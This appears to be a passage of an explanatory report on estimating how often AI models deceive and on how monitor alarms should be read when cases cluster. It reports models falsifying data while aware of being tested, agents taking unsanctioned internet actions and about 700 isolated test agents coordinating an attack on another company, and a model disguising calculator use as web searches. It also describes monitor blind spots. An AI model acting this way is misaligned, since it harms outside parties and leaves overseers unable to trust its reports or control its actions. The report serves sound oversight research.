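The card also includes an outside test of the model-level hypothesis by Apollo Research, which tests models for strategic deception. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But across all of Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it was being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on its reasoning effort. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in these tests are not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could produce the same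 results as one that always behaves well.

### Estimating how common misbehaviour is

These flag rates range from 0.01% to 4.8%, largely because they measure different things. OpenAI notes that its measure of deception includes fairly minor kinds, and one of its categories covers failing to cite sources when told to. A developer therefore can't use this flag rate as a base rate for serious deception.

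OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to estimate such rates before a model is released. The company takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes the old model's last response and has the new model write a replacement. It tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour. The predicted rates typically differed by a factor of 1.5 from the rates later measured in real use, and the largest errors were around a factor of 10.

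Errors of this size in the base rate would matter little in the hypothetical case. If deception were 1.5 times as common as the developer thought, 1.3% of alarms would be true instead of 0.9%, and if it were 10 times as common, about 8% would be. But the predicted and measured rates both come from automated monitors, so their agreement shows that the simulation is realistic without showing that the flags are correct.

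OpenAI also doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and notes that a sample of a million conversations would probably miss a failure that happens once in ten million. The hypothetical case's rate of 1 in 100,000 is only just within the method's range. Outside researchers, who cannot see private conversations, can run the same simulation on WildChat, a public collection, but their estimates are less accurate, with an average error of a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent conversations from OpenAI's own users.

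### When cases are neither rare nor independent

The calculation for 10 million interactions assumes that deception is rare and that cases are independent of each other. Two incidents in July 2026 show that both assumptions can be badly wrong.

AISI's *Incident Report* comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, or 8%, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations, though AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. The runs were very unevenly distributed:

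| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

If the runs were independent, 10 out of 122 would give a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 15% for the underlying rate. But AISI says that the 19 actions it catalogued were not separate incidents and came mainly from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. Later agents found and reused things an earlier one had left behind. Several runs also shared a mistake in their instructions, which led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond its scope. The mistake does not fully explain the actions, because some agents with correct instructions did the same. The same events can therefore be counted as 19 actions, 10 runs or only a few independent cases.

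The 8% is also not a base rate for ordinary use, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, only that it is possible, sustained and new.

The incident METR investigated was much larger. OpenAI had started tests with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them made contact with each other, and about 700 of those joined a single attack on another company. Many of the agents in contact had unintentionally impossible tasks. Redwood Research, which took part in the investigation, estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity.

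The rate depends heavily on the reference class, since the 700 were 58% of the agents in contact but at most a few per cent of all those OpenAI had started. Neither figure is a good prediction for the next test. If 20,000 agents each had an independent 3.5% chance of joining, the number that joined would nearly always be between 650 and 750. But perhaps hardly any would have joined if the agents had not found a way to communicate.

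Agents' behaviour can cluster even if they don't communicate, because they share weights and often circumstances. In training, GPT-5.1 learned to use a browser tool as a calculator and present this as a web search, a habit OpenAI calls calculator hacking. Every copy of the model had the habit, so it appeared repeatedly in unrelated conversations. False alarms also cluster, because a detector has the same weights every time it runs. If one spy story triggers a false alarm, similar ones probably will too.

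### How clustering changes what an alarm is worth

Suppose that all 100 deceptive interactions in the hypothetical case come from one kind of task, which makes up 10,000 of the day's 10 million interactions. The detector and its error rates are the same as before:

| | Interactions | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one kind of task | 10,000 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
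| Everything else | 9,990,000 | 0 | 9,990 | 0% |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |

The average of 0.9% no longer applies to any of the alarms. Once reviewers have verified one case in the affected task, they should look closely at every alarm from that task and pay much less attention to alarms from other tasks. At AISI, an alert about unusual data transfers led staff to a single run, and they found the other cases by going through all 122 runs.

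But a large group of similar alarms may be harmless. If the same model also runs a detective game in which characters lie, and the detector flags half of the game's 10,000 daily interactions, the game will produce 5,000 false alarms, compared with 100 alarms from the task where the model is actually deceptive. The developer can usually tell the two groups apart by reading ten alarms from each, since about nine of the ten from the affected task will be true and all ten from the game will be false.

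OpenAI did something similar with GPT-5.5, grouping flagged transcripts by the user's situation and the model's harmful action. After human review, the groups covered 86.4% of the flags. Staff could then inspect a manageable number of recurring patterns, such as the agent acting when the user had only asked a question.

Deception may also cluster in time. Suppose the model deceives 10,000 times on one day in every hundred and never on the others, which is the same average rate. On the bad day there are about 19,000 alarms, almost twice the usual number, and 47% of them are true. But the count would also double if a product change raised the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.2%. A random sample of 20 alarms would probably be enough to identify the cause, because about nine would be true if the model had been deceptive and none would be if only the false-positive rate had risen.

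Clustering also weakens comparisons between models. If the 107 severe flags for Astra and Sol came in groups of five with a common cause, there would be only about 21 independent events, and chance could produce a split as uneven as 34 to 73 about one time in eleven.

Missed cases can cluster as well. A detector with 90% sensitivity might have a 90% chance of catching each deceptive interaction, or it might always catch nine out of ten equally common kinds of deception and never catch the tenth. In the second case, a model that deceived only in the tenth way would never set off a true alarm, no matter how many interactions the developer monitored.

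OpenAI tested how its monitor would handle unfamiliar misbehaviour by removing each category from the monitor's instructions in turn. Of the cases that the full monitor rated as severity 3, 95% still got at least a 2, but fewer than half got a 3, the level at which people usually read the transcript. Having people read the lower-rated cases too would give them far more to review. In the simulation with 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 and about 7,400 at severity 1 or 2. OpenAI is instead developing further monitoring stages that would pass on low-severity cases only if they look new or unusual.
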